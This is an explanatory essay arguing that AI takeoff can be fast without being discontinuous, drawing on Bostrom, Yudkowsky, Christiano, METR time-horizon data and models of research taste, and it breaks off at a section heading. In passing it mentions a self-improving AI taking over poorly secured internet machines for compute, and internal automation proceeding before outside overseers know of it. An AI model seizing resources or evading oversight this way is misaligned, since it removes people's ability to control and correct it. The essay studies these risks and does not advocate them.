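# Hard takeoff without a discontinuity: how steep returns near human-level AI research could produce rapid capability gain

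## Fast takeoff and discontinuous takeoff are different claims

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last and what the world will look like during it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* fixed much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Many later writers use only the terms soft and hard takeoff. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, describes a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that lasts months or less. This definition of hard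 takeoff doesn't specify the shape of the curve of AI capability, so one may be a sudden leap or a steep, unbroken climb.

"Human-level" is a vague threshold because AI systems are much better at some things than at others. Skill at AI research matters most for speed, since a system with that skill can help build its successor. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that AI systems could match their builders at research well before anyone would call them human-level in general. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work.

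### What AI progress consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training run changes those numbers through many small corrections until the model does well on its training material. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses, and companies increase it by buying more or better chips or by running them for longer.

The other way to get a better model is to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, and can expect roughly the model that the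 old methods would have produced with twelve times the compute. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the main form of software progress, and it can speed up without new chip factories.

Those efficiency gains come from research. An AI researcher proposes an idea, such as a change to the model's structure or a different mix of training data, then writes the code, runs an experiment (usually on a small model, because large runs are expensive) and tries to work out what the result means. That last step can be the hardest, since many ideas fail and a failure usually has several possible explanations. Nearly all of this happens on computers, so AI systems could take over the work without robots or new laboratories, although the experiments would still require chips and time.

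### How long it lasts, and whether anything jumps

People who argue about takeoff often conflate how long it will last with whether it will be discontinuous. In this debate, a "discontinuity" is a jump in some measure of progress above its earlier trend.

AI Impacts looks for advances that land well above the past trend in some measure of progress. It sizes each discontinuity by the number of years of progress at the old rate that would have produced the same improvement. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 500 at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The actual history of computer chess includes one from 2007, worth a bit over five years. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones. The count leaves out measures that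 start at zero, because the first advance on such a measure would equal infinitely many years of past progress.

Whether a takeoff counts as discontinuous depends on a judgment about how to extend the past trend, and also on which quantity one plots. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a fast takeoff in which AI systems' cognitive abilities grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, hardly improves for most of that time, then advances within months, weeks or days by as much as it would have in centuries at the old human rate. This takeoff would show no discontinuity on a plot of AI ability but an enormous one on a plot of battery performance.

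AI Impacts accepts that feedback, in which each advance in AI makes the next come a little sooner, is not strictly a discontinuity, because no single step goes far beyond the one before. It adds that if growth became fast enough, soon enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it. A reader can therefore share all of the group's scepticism about jumps and still expect a hard takeoff. AI Impacts also doubts that feedback will have this effect, because positive feedback loops are common in the world and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate it. That is a reasonable default, but it is separate from the argument about jumps, and a good model of AI research could overturn it without evidence of any past discontinuity.

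Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and he predicted that this would happen. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would already mean a transformed economy. AI Impacts estimates that output has almost never doubled over a given period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and that both exceptions came before 3000 BC.

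A slow takeoff could still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. Taking human output as one unit, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about an eightieth of what humans did. The total therefore rose from roughly one unit to two over those four years, and ordinary economic growth pushes the increase past a full doubling. This economy passes the test for a slow takeoff, although AI accounted for about 1 per cent of output only four years before it accounted for half.

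Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known defender of sudden takeoff, raises a different objection. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly ended the human economy. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep earlier systems out of most industries. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval and manufacture take up the rest of the year. If he is right, world output could fail Christiano's test even if AI ability had risen smoothly throughout. The test is therefore good evidence about how gradually AI reaches the economy, but weaker evidence about how gradually AI improves.

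### Who holds which view

Once duration and jumps are separate questions, there are four possible combinations, and three of them have clear holders.

| | No jump in AI ability above trend | A jump in AI ability above trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff lasts months or less** | The AI Futures Project's takeoff model | Yudkowsky's hard takeoff |
| **Takeoff lasts years or more** | Christiano's slow takeoff | No prominent holder |

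The top left cell is the view at issue in a hard takeoff without a discontinuity. Planned Obsolescence cites the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a case of growth that is rapid and smooth at once. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that tabulates the positions of several writers, attributes a similar combination to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo: an intelligence explosion, no discontinuity, and even so a single project that gets massively ahead. (The page warns that Kokotajlo has more than one scenario in mind.)

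*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, sorts the people in the table by whether they expect an intelligence explosion, which it defines as AI speeding up its own progress until the rate approaches vertical over a large range. It groups Christiano with Yudkowsky because both expect an explosion. Christiano expects years of visible acceleration first, with economic doubling times of around a year along the way. He also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, but he still forecasts a world economy that ends up doubling every few weeks or months.

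None of the four positions in that mapping project combines a jump in capability with no intelligence explosion, though the combination is coherent. Whole brain emulation, copying a human brain into software, is the most obvious way it could happen. A project 99 per cent of the way to an emulation would presumably have far less than 99 per cent of its abilities, so the last step would be a jump. If emulations then proved hard to improve, a long takeoff would follow.

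The difference between the two cells in the top row matters because some plans for keeping advanced AI under control rely on weaker, better-understood systems to supervise slightly stronger ones. A large jump in capability would leave no intermediate systems to do the supervising, while a steep but continuous increase would produce them and give their operators perhaps weeks to study each one.

### From Good's machine to Christiano's reply

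In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen. The second machine might take an afternoon or a decade. The argument also starts with a machine already far above human level, so it doesn't cover the approach to human level, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

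In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) added a claim about rate. He compared self-improving AI to an investor who reinvests bond interest in more bonds and gets compound growth, while one who keeps a fixed sum in bonds gets linear growth. He argued that when a system's improvements increase its ability to improve, progress should either peter out quickly or run away ("go FOOM"), because a gentle rise on a human timescale would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader commented that the growth constant in an equation for compound growth can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. The reader has a point, since compounding alone does not determine whether a doubling takes a day or ten years, and Yudkowsky wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively.

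The same post gives several other reasons for expecting jumps that do not depend on compounding. An AI that was improving itself slowly might suddenly gain far more computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly secured machines on the internet. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might produce a tenfold speed-up. Chips perform billions of steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times, so the right software might produce very fast thought on hardware that people already own. He also expected a jump once an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a textbook on it. Any of these arguments could be wrong without weakening the case for fast feedback. In 2008 they were presented together, which helps explain why "hard" and "discontinuous" became near-synonyms.

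According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom defines the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort rises as AI nears human level, because success attracts money and people. It rises much faster after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when most of the improvement starts to come from the system's own work. If recalcitrance holds steady or falls during this time, the ratio rises and takeoff is fast or moderate.

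The crossover is hard to reach. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Google's staff search the web for a couple of minutes a day, about half a per cent of their working time, so the improvement saves 0.05 per cent of their labour and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, a product has to supply most of what goes into making its next version. An AI system that does AI research might meet that condition where a search engine cannot, but Bostrom's chapter doesn't estimate how near the crossover is, and partly for that reason the guide's author finds the case for speed insufficient. The discussion under the guide also includes a good objection to Bostrom's suggestion that a newly human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet or moving to more hardware. Developers would probably have used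 both well before the AI reached human level. Large language models have borne this out, since their training begins with reading much of the internet.

Christiano's 2018 essay generalises that objection. Before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that helps slightly. Each speeds up the development of the next. By the time a system can run the whole research process alone, its predecessors will already be doing much of the work, and progress will already be fast.

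Yudkowsky answered with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows without limit, so a tiny change in design makes a vast difference in output. He agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come first but denied that this was reassuring, since it might come only a month or an hour earlier. Astral Codex Ten found the analogy hard to apply because AI research has no clear counterpart to neutrons that escape or go to waste, so a system that can keep finding improvements at all is, in a sense, already critical. The blog also observed that in some laboratories interns do much of the work while a professor solves the few problems they cannot, which suggests that partial ability at research is worth something. Christiano has the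 better case on partial ability, but Yudkowsky's reply on timing stands, because an orderly sequence of weaker systems can still go by in a few weeks.

Christiano roughly estimated that the efficiency of AI would double about once a year while humans did the research. Once AI did most of the work, he expected progress to be perhaps twice as fast, with a doubling every six months, and then to follow a roughly hyperbolic path. Each doubling on a hyperbolic path takes less time than the last, whereas doublings on an exponential path all take the same time. In the simplest hyperbolic case the time halves, from six months to three months to six weeks. These intervals never total more than a year, however many are included, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date and must fail before then. Christiano offered these estimates in discussion, and the most important part, the shape after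 the first six-month doubling, has the least data behind it. They do show that the leading critic of discontinuous takeoff described a path with no jump and several doublings in its last few months.

Both camps expected extremely fast progress after AI reached human level. Christiano wrote that they mainly disagreed about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, rather than after, and *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him calling an intelligence explosion "very likely". The old argument implies a discontinuity only with an added premise, that self-improvement dies out below some threshold and sustains itself above it. Yudkowsky thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans hinted at such a threshold. Without the premise, progress still becomes very fast, but only after accelerating for some time. AI also reaches human level earlier than it otherwise would, other things being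 equal, because earlier AI systems have helped with the research.

### The argument as a chain

A hard takeoff without a discontinuity follows from five assumptions, none of which involves a jump:

1. The inputs to AI progress, chiefly effective compute, grow smoothly.
2. That growth carries AI ability at research through the human range, from a weak researcher to the best, in a short time.
3. Research output rises steeply with ability in that range, so that a modest gain in skill produces much more progress.
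4. The extra output raises AI ability again, by enough to keep the loop going as easy discoveries run out.
5. Neither a shortage of compute for experiments nor the time each round takes breaks the loop.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sets conditions for a software-driven intelligence explosion that overlap with the last two assumptions. Further gains in intelligence must not become sharply harder to find, there must be no ceiling just above human level, and the pace must depend on intelligence rather than on physical processes that can't be sped up. The first three assumptions concern how suddenly the loop strengthens, which these conditions don't specify.

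The chain can also hold in part. Suppose AI crosses the human range within a few months and research runs ten times as fast as before, but each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes far more work than the last. The laboratory makes perhaps ten years of discoveries in the first year. Then the work needed outgrows the extra research that better AI supplies, and progress slows again. Progress also slows if there are plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Either way, the acceleration is brief. It can still be a hard takeoff if capabilities advance far enough before it ends. Ten years of progress in one year would be startling even if research then returned to its old pace. If AI instead took a decade to go from weak researcher to the best, the feedback loop might eventually be just as strong, but people would have seen research speed up for years.

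## Why a smooth curve can look like a jump

Whether AI progress seems to jump depends partly on the scale of the graph. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. But as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Elo is a logarithmic measure of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third each year and tenfold in eight years.

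General intelligence is harder to plot than chess because it has no agreed unit. Ord notes that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. The same progress could then be exponential on one natural scale and linear on another, or show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on the other.

Some scales can even turn modest progress into an infinite quantity. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system works through a stream of similar tasks, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month:

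| Month | Accuracy | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column goes to infinity in month five, although the only change is that the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for this kind of infinity, which comes from the choice of measure.

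Changing the scale cannot create a literal break in a continuous curve. If accuracy passes through every value between 98 and 99 per cent, the number of tasks per failure passes through every value between 50 and 100. But AI Impacts defines a discontinuity by comparison with the past trend, and that comparison depends on the scale. In the table, accuracy never leaves its trend, but the number of tasks per failure rises by 5 in the first month and by 50 in the fourth, which is ten months of progress at the initial rate. Any claim about whether AI progress contains a jump is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

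The time between two concrete milestones is a safer measure of takeoff than the shape of a curve, because stretching the vertical axis doesn't change it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its forecasts, measures takeoff this way. It forecasts the time from an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project, to later milestones. But the choice of scale matters again if a milestone isn't concrete. The same model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. "Twice" has no meaning without a scale. In chess, for example, doubling a lead in Elo points squares the odds rather than doubling them.

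### Small gains in reliability, much longer tasks

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, where length means the time a person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR gives a system tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate against the time humans need, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours.

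Time horizons can grow very quickly while the underlying skill barely seems to change. Suppose a task consists of a chain of steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the 50 per cent horizon:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

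At *p* = 0.99 the horizon is about 69 steps, and at *p* = 0.999 it is about 693. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks negligible on such a test, but it raises the chance of completing a 300-step job from 5 to 74 per cent.

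If a system's error rate halves at regular intervals, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate doubles at regular intervals. This steady improvement can look like a jump to people who care about tasks of one particular length, because on those tasks the system goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable within a few doublings.

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumption to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. An AI system then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. If that length is one day's work, the system has only a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. If the failure rate were constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third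 as long as the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth as long. METR found 80 per cent horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as 50 per cent ones, so success falls off more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the risk of failure may change over time. Its shape parameter, *k*, is 1 if the risk is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This seemed to show that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, perhaps because it has understood the problem. Ord found the result convincing and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents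 Decline as a Task Goes On*.

That may have been premature. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If an AI system has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and a thousand minutes on the rest, it succeeds at about 75 per cent of ten-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched this result would imply about 5 per cent success at a hundred minutes, but the mixture gives 47 per cent, because the system still completes most of the easy tasks. The failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant on every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these mixtures can reproduce Hamilton's falling curves exactly, and that such curves can't even rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

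Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs suggested a rising failure rate for most of the leading models tested. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested the assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps opened a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues had already found something similar with running sums. Models became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

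The shape of the failure curve matters for takeoff because it affects how much gains compound. If the failure rate drops tenfold at every point in a task, the 50 per cent horizon grows by a factor of 10^(1/*k*). That is tenfold for a constant rate (*k* = 1) and about 46-fold at *k* = 0.6, but only about threefold at *k* = 2, which is close to Zhao's typical estimate for the leading models in METR's newer data. In all three cases a small improvement still produces a large gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain, especially at the high reliability that much useful work needs. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the 99 per cent horizon differ twentyfold.

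### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The AI Futures Project expects the horizon trend to "eventually shoot to infinity" because it thinks AI systems will one day outperform humans at tasks of every length. METR (2026) also sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. But a system with an infinite horizon wouldn't necessarily be AGI. As Ord explains, an infinite horizon would mean only that the system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning on the job or at original work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

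If a system's success rate levelled off at 60 per cent and stayed there however long the task, its 50 per cent time horizon would be infinite even though it failed 40 per cent of the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people, and METR warns that it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would imply about an AI's ability to do a three-year job. A curve of time horizons heading straight up could therefore mean only that task length had stopped limiting a system on one type of work.

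The trend also depends on the reliability threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's human testers, whose success rate also falls as tasks get longer. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50 per cent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

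Similar arithmetic underlies a long dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. If such abilities are common, ability at AI research might arrive in the same way, even though effective compute grows smoothly.

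Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models, are a product of how tests are scored. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. If a test gives credit only when all five tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly *p*⁵, where *p* is the chance of getting one token right. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. When they gave the smaller models many more questions, models that had seemed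 to score zero did slightly better than chance.

This is a good explanation of why many jumps appear, but the jumps still matter. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, so an all-or-nothing score is often what matters most to the user. Forecasters should track the gradual measure because it gives some warning of them.

Some jumps remain after a change of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and measured the probability they gave to the correct answer on two sets of exam questions. This continuous measure also improved only after the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, in models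 of 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten copies of each size trained from different random starting points. The probability of the right next token stayed tiny for much of training, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Larger models usually jumped earlier, and some small ones never did.

The leap came from a change inside the model, which had learned which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the leap, most of the skill appeared there too. So changes in scoring can't explain every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, reaches the same conclusion.

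These are tiny models and very narrow skills, though. A large model acquires thousands of such skills at different times, so its overall ability can rise smoothly even if each skill arrives abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same combination of steady overall improvement and specific abilities that emerge unpredictably. One of its examples is a sharp improvement at adding large numbers when people prompted models to work step by step. A sudden skill would produce a sudden takeoff only if the lack of it had been holding back many other abilities. AI research may depend on a skill like that, but experiments on models of this size can't show whether it does.

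### Progress between releases

People outside an AI company see its progress only as separate models, released months apart. If a company keeps releasing a model every four months while its research speeds up tenfold, each new model will contain forty months of progress at the old pace, instead of four. Ord lists these larger steps among the dangers of letting AI build its own successors, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

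A company could keep the steps small by releasing models ten times as often. But outside testers and customers need time with each model, and a company in a race may prefer to keep its best systems to itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the AI systems most relevant to automating AI research are used inside the companies first. Much of the automation could happen before anyone outside knew about it. They add that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

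If a company working at ten times the old pace released nothing for six months, its next public model would reflect five years of progress at the old pace. Its own engineers would have worked with every version in between, but nobody outside the company could have studied these intermediate systems, which make a takeoff without jumps easier to supervise.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Faster progress also widens the capability gap between developers. If the leader advances ten times as fast as before, a rival four months behind lacks the equivalent of forty months of progress at the old pace. The gap grows even if the rival follows exactly the same path, with the same acceleration, four months later.

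Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month lag corresponded to a difference in Epoch AI's index of overall capability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If progress were ten times faster, a ten-month lag would equal more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating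 the gap as a single number, since that hides which abilities the open models have caught up on.

None of these figures directly measures the lead that would matter most in a takeoff. They compare published models and leave out the ones closed developers are using internally, so the true lead over open models is longer. But the leader's nearest rival is probably another closed developer, which may be much less than four months behind.

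The gap in ability also depends on why rivals lag. Rivals spend part of the delay on research, either working out how the leader did something or finding another way to do it. If AI speeds up their research tenfold as well, four months of this work takes about twelve days, and the gap stays at four months of progress at the old pace. Other parts of the delay, such as obtaining chips or completing a long training run, may not shrink much. The more of the lag these make up, the closer it stays to four months on the calendar, and the closer the gap in ability gets to forty months of progress at the old pace.

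Followers have an easier job than leaders because they can study published models and methods and skip the dead ends. Today's four-month lag already reflects that advantage. A leader that kept its best systems internal would remove much of that advantage when each month of lead mattered most, though leaks or departing staff could restore some of it.

A rival that never reaches the faster pace keeps falling further behind. After a year, a lead that began at four months would equal 112 months of progress at the old pace. But if the leader's progress slows because good ideas run out or chips run short, a rival on the same path reaches the same level a few months later. The lead then has lasting effects only if the leader used it in the meantime. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, though they think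 the spread of AI capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power.

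## How research output depends on ability near the human level

A lead of a few months matters so much only if research speeds up greatly, and the tenfold speed-up in the last examples was an assumption. AI whose ability rises smoothly could cause such a speed-up within months only if research output rises much faster than ability near the human level. The oldest argument that it might do so is based on evolution.

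### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans do science. If such a small biological change made such a large difference, a small improvement to an AI system might do the same. AI Impacts also describes a version of the argument that compares humans with one another. Brain size seems to correlate with intelligence, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in a few abilities, such as coming up with new theories in physics.

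AI Impacts mainly replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans excel at. It selected for short-term physical and social success, and skill at science was a side effect. It is far from clear that humans outdid earlier hominids at this kind of success by more than those hominids outdid other animals. If evolution had always selected for the things humans excel at, AI Impacts argues, it would probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities. AI companies do select for research skill, since they test their models on programming and research problems and build on whatever works. AI systems that are weak at research should therefore come before ones that are strong at it, and they have.

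This argument is a good answer to the idea of a sudden leap, but it doesn't show that research output rises slowly with ability. Selection for research would produce minds between chimpanzee and human, and each might still produce several times as much research as the one before. AI Impacts leaves the question open. It also suspects that much of the human advantage comes from working in groups, because language lets people build on each other's discoveries. If that is right, AI has already had most of the benefit, since language models learn from much of what people have written.

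The comparison between apes and humans also covers the wrong range of ability. Apes do no research, but a takeoff depends on how research output changes as AI improves from the level of a mediocre researcher to slightly beyond the best. Human researchers already span most of that range, so their records are better evidence.

### How unequal researchers are

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley counted the papers that staff at large research laboratories had published. A few people published many times as much as their typical colleagues. The counts roughly followed a lognormal distribution, the pattern that appears when many independent factors multiply together.

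Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on eight skills, including thinking of a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up well. If a scientist's output is proportional to the product of all eight, someone who is 50 per cent better at each produces about 25 times as much, and someone who is 10 per cent better at each produces about twice as much.

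A modest gain in ability can become a large gain in output this way, and the same would apply to an AI system that improved a little at everything. The evidence for this is indirect, though. Papers are a poor measure of discoveries, and successful scientists attract better students, equipment and collaborators, so the gap in output between two people is partly a gap in resources. The gain is also this large only if every skill improves. An AI that became 50 per cent better at just three of the eight would produce about 3.4 times as much.

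### Research taste as a multiplier

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* bases its forecast partly on differences between researchers, especially in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The AI Futures Project explained this focus in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario quoted in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. It argued that once AI writes the code, a laboratory soon runs short of chips and of time to wait for experiments, and must then choose better experiments to learn more. In the model, research effort is therefore taste multiplied by the number of experiments the laboratory can complete, so a laboratory with twice the taste learns twice as much from each experiment.

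In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7 (a standard deviation measures how widely a group is spread). Taste also follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor, about 1.53. An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold.

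The model assumes that AI takes over from every researcher whose taste it exceeds, and it then averages taste across the whole laboratory. Applied to the figures above, this rule gives the following results:

| AI's taste, compared with the median researcher | Value per experiment, compared with a laboratory without AI |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 1.00 |
| 1 below | 1.02 |
| Equal | 1.12 |
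| 1 above | 1.46 |
| 2 above | 2.14 |
| 3 above | 3.25 |
| 4 above | 4.95 |

The AI improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but this adds about 2 per cent to what the laboratory learns between the first two rows and about 50 per cent near the top of the human range. The gap arises because a laboratory can ignore an AI whose taste is worse than its own staff's. Better AI taste therefore adds almost nothing to what the laboratory learns until it overtakes some of the researchers, and further gains have their full effect once it has overtaken all of them.

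The model extends the same curve beyond the human range, multiplying what a researcher gets out of each experiment by 3.7 for every 3.1 standard deviations. A reader of the model calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would therefore get about 50 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher (about 45 without rounding). The reader didn't know whether that was right, and nobody else can know, because no human researcher has been close to that level. Perhaps the best available experiment is only a few times as informative as the one a top researcher would pick. The model caps taste, which eventually bends the curve down, but its developers consider the exponential a good approximation around the human range.

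Answers to a survey of 12 people implied that a standard deviation near the top of the profession is worth about as much as one nearer the middle, as the formula requires. This is some support for the formula, but the answers are opinions about a quantity that is very hard to observe. According to *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, there has been little work on how much AI research would speed up with better taste.

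Averaging over the whole staff is also doubtful, because a few senior people set the directions in a real laboratory and probably count for more than their share of the headcount. An AI with better taste than the median researcher would then add less than the table suggests. In the extreme case, where the best researcher in a thousand chooses every experiment, AI taste adds nothing until it passes 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and each further standard deviation adds about 50 per cent. The rise would start later and be more abrupt.

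Another objection is that researchers seem to acquire taste by watching many experiments succeed and fail, and that this taste becomes less useful as the field moves on to methods nobody has experience with. An AI that needed far more examples than a person to develop good judgement might keep falling behind at the frontier, even if it had read all of the company's old experiment logs. On the other hand, the best researcher in a field can find ideas that nobody else can. An AI slightly better than that researcher could find ideas beyond even that person's reach, and its first discoveries could be worth more than a smooth curve predicts.

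Using the model's own numbers, the returns to taste are not steep enough to support the argument by themselves. As AI goes from the median researcher's taste to three standard deviations above it, the laboratory's value per experiment roughly triples. A tenfold gain from taste alone would require an AI about 5.7 standard deviations above the median, which is well outside the human range. If research speeds up tenfold soon after AI reaches human level, better taste cannot be the only cause.

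### Millions of copies

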